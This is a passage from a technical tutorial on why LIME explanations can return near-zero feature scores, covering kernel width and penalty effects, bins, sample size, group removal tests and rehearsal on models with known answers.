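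The next table gives approximate scores for an input with ten features, using 1,000 copies, a penalty of 1 and a distance that counts missing features.

| Kernel width σ | q | Control (should be 0.10) | "Both equal", with penalty | "Both equal", without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
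| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The score for "both equal" is 0.02 with both the widest and narrowest kernels, but higher in between. Someone who tried only those two widths would conclude that width made no difference. The control shows that at σ = 0.5 the penalty has removed about 98% of every coefficient.

It's better to avoid the problem by drawing copies directly at the desired q and weighting them equally, as Tan and colleagues do. The penalty then shrinks each coefficient by about 1% or less if n·q(1−q) is at least 100λ, where n is the number of copies. At q = 0.9 and λ = 1, that takes about 1,100 copies. Rerunning the fit with λ = 0.1 is a useful extra test. If the scores barely change, the penalty isn't the cause, but if they grow several times larger, it probably is.

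### Bins and sample size

For tables, one test is to repeat the explanation with five bins instead of four, and again with no bins. A column whose bins cancelled will usually then get a score clearly different from zero. In simulations with a known structure, *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) found that LIME's scores depended heavily on the kernel width and the number of bins. Narrower kernels recovered the structure better, but according to the paper, there is no known, widely accepted way to choose these settings when the structure is unknown.

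Using more copies of the review helps distinguish a small score from noise. With 5,000 copies at q = 1/2, only about five lack all ten words of praise, and all the variation in the output comes from those five. The sampling error of each coefficient is about 0.0009, so the ten words, whose true score is 0.0019, don't stand out from the 190 words whose true score is zero. With 100,000 copies, the error is about 0.0002 and the ten words are easy to pick out, but adding copies doesn't change a flat output.

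### Removing and keeping features in groups

Two passes through the review take much less computation than that. The first pass removes each word alone, which takes 200 outputs, all 0.99. The second keeps each word alone and removes the other 199. Ten of these outputs are 0.99 and the rest are 0.01. No single word is necessary and any one of ten is enough, so the ten can replace one another. The two passes correspond to keep probabilities near 1 and near 0, respectively.

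Removing the ten words together, while leaving the other 190 in place, confirms the result. The output falls to 0.01, and putting back any one of the ten restores it to 0.99. Including those for the original and the empty text, all these tests take about 410 model outputs, less than a tenth of the number LIME uses by default.

Keeping one word at a time fails if the model needs at least two of the ten, because no single word is then enough. Sampling at q = 0.1 still works and again gives each of the ten a score of 0.38. For "both equal", the first pass already reveals the effect that the surrogate missed.

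eli5 uses group removal to check an explanation that has clear scores. A classifier gave a message about kidney stones a 0.995 probability of being about medicine. After the tutorial deleted six highlighted words, the probability fell to 0.376 and the top class became Christianity. With a near-zero explanation there are no highlighted words to delete, so the groups have to come from another source, such as the pass that keeps each word alone or a list of near-synonyms.

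### Rehearsing on a model with a known answer

A useful test is to run the explainer on a made-up function that has the suspected cause built in. For the example, the function would output 0.99 if any of ten chosen words is present and 0.01 otherwise. If the explainer gives clear scores for this function at the same settings, interchangeable words can't be the whole explanation. If it gives near-zero scores, interchangeable words could still be the cause, and the group removals on the real model show whether they are.

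*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides ready-made tests of this kind by pairing hand-built neural networks with artificial data. LIME's mean squared error was 0.064 on both a network that implements OR over ten inputs and one that implements AND. By the paper's definition of the right answer, an all-zero explanation would have an error of about 0.09 on random inputs, so LIME did only modestly better. On a plain weighted sum, the version of LIME without a penalty made no measurable error.

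They also trained a language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. In the more reliable of two versions, removing one part of the prompt at a time assigned all the credit to the trigger, while LIME assigned the trigger 37%. Removing one part at a time is an excellent test when a single word determines the response, as it did here.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) generates artificial data with separate controls for how strongly the features are correlated and how much of the signal comes from pure interactions. A user can raise one while holding the other fixed to see which pushes the scores toward zero.

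A model trained on artificial data may not have learned the formula that generated the data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) therefore runs each explainer twice, first on the formula itself and then on models trained on noisy samples from it. Any error in the first run comes from the explainer. If the near-zero scores appear only in the second run, the trained model has probably learned something other than the formula, and the next step is to examine that model instead of adjusting the explainer.
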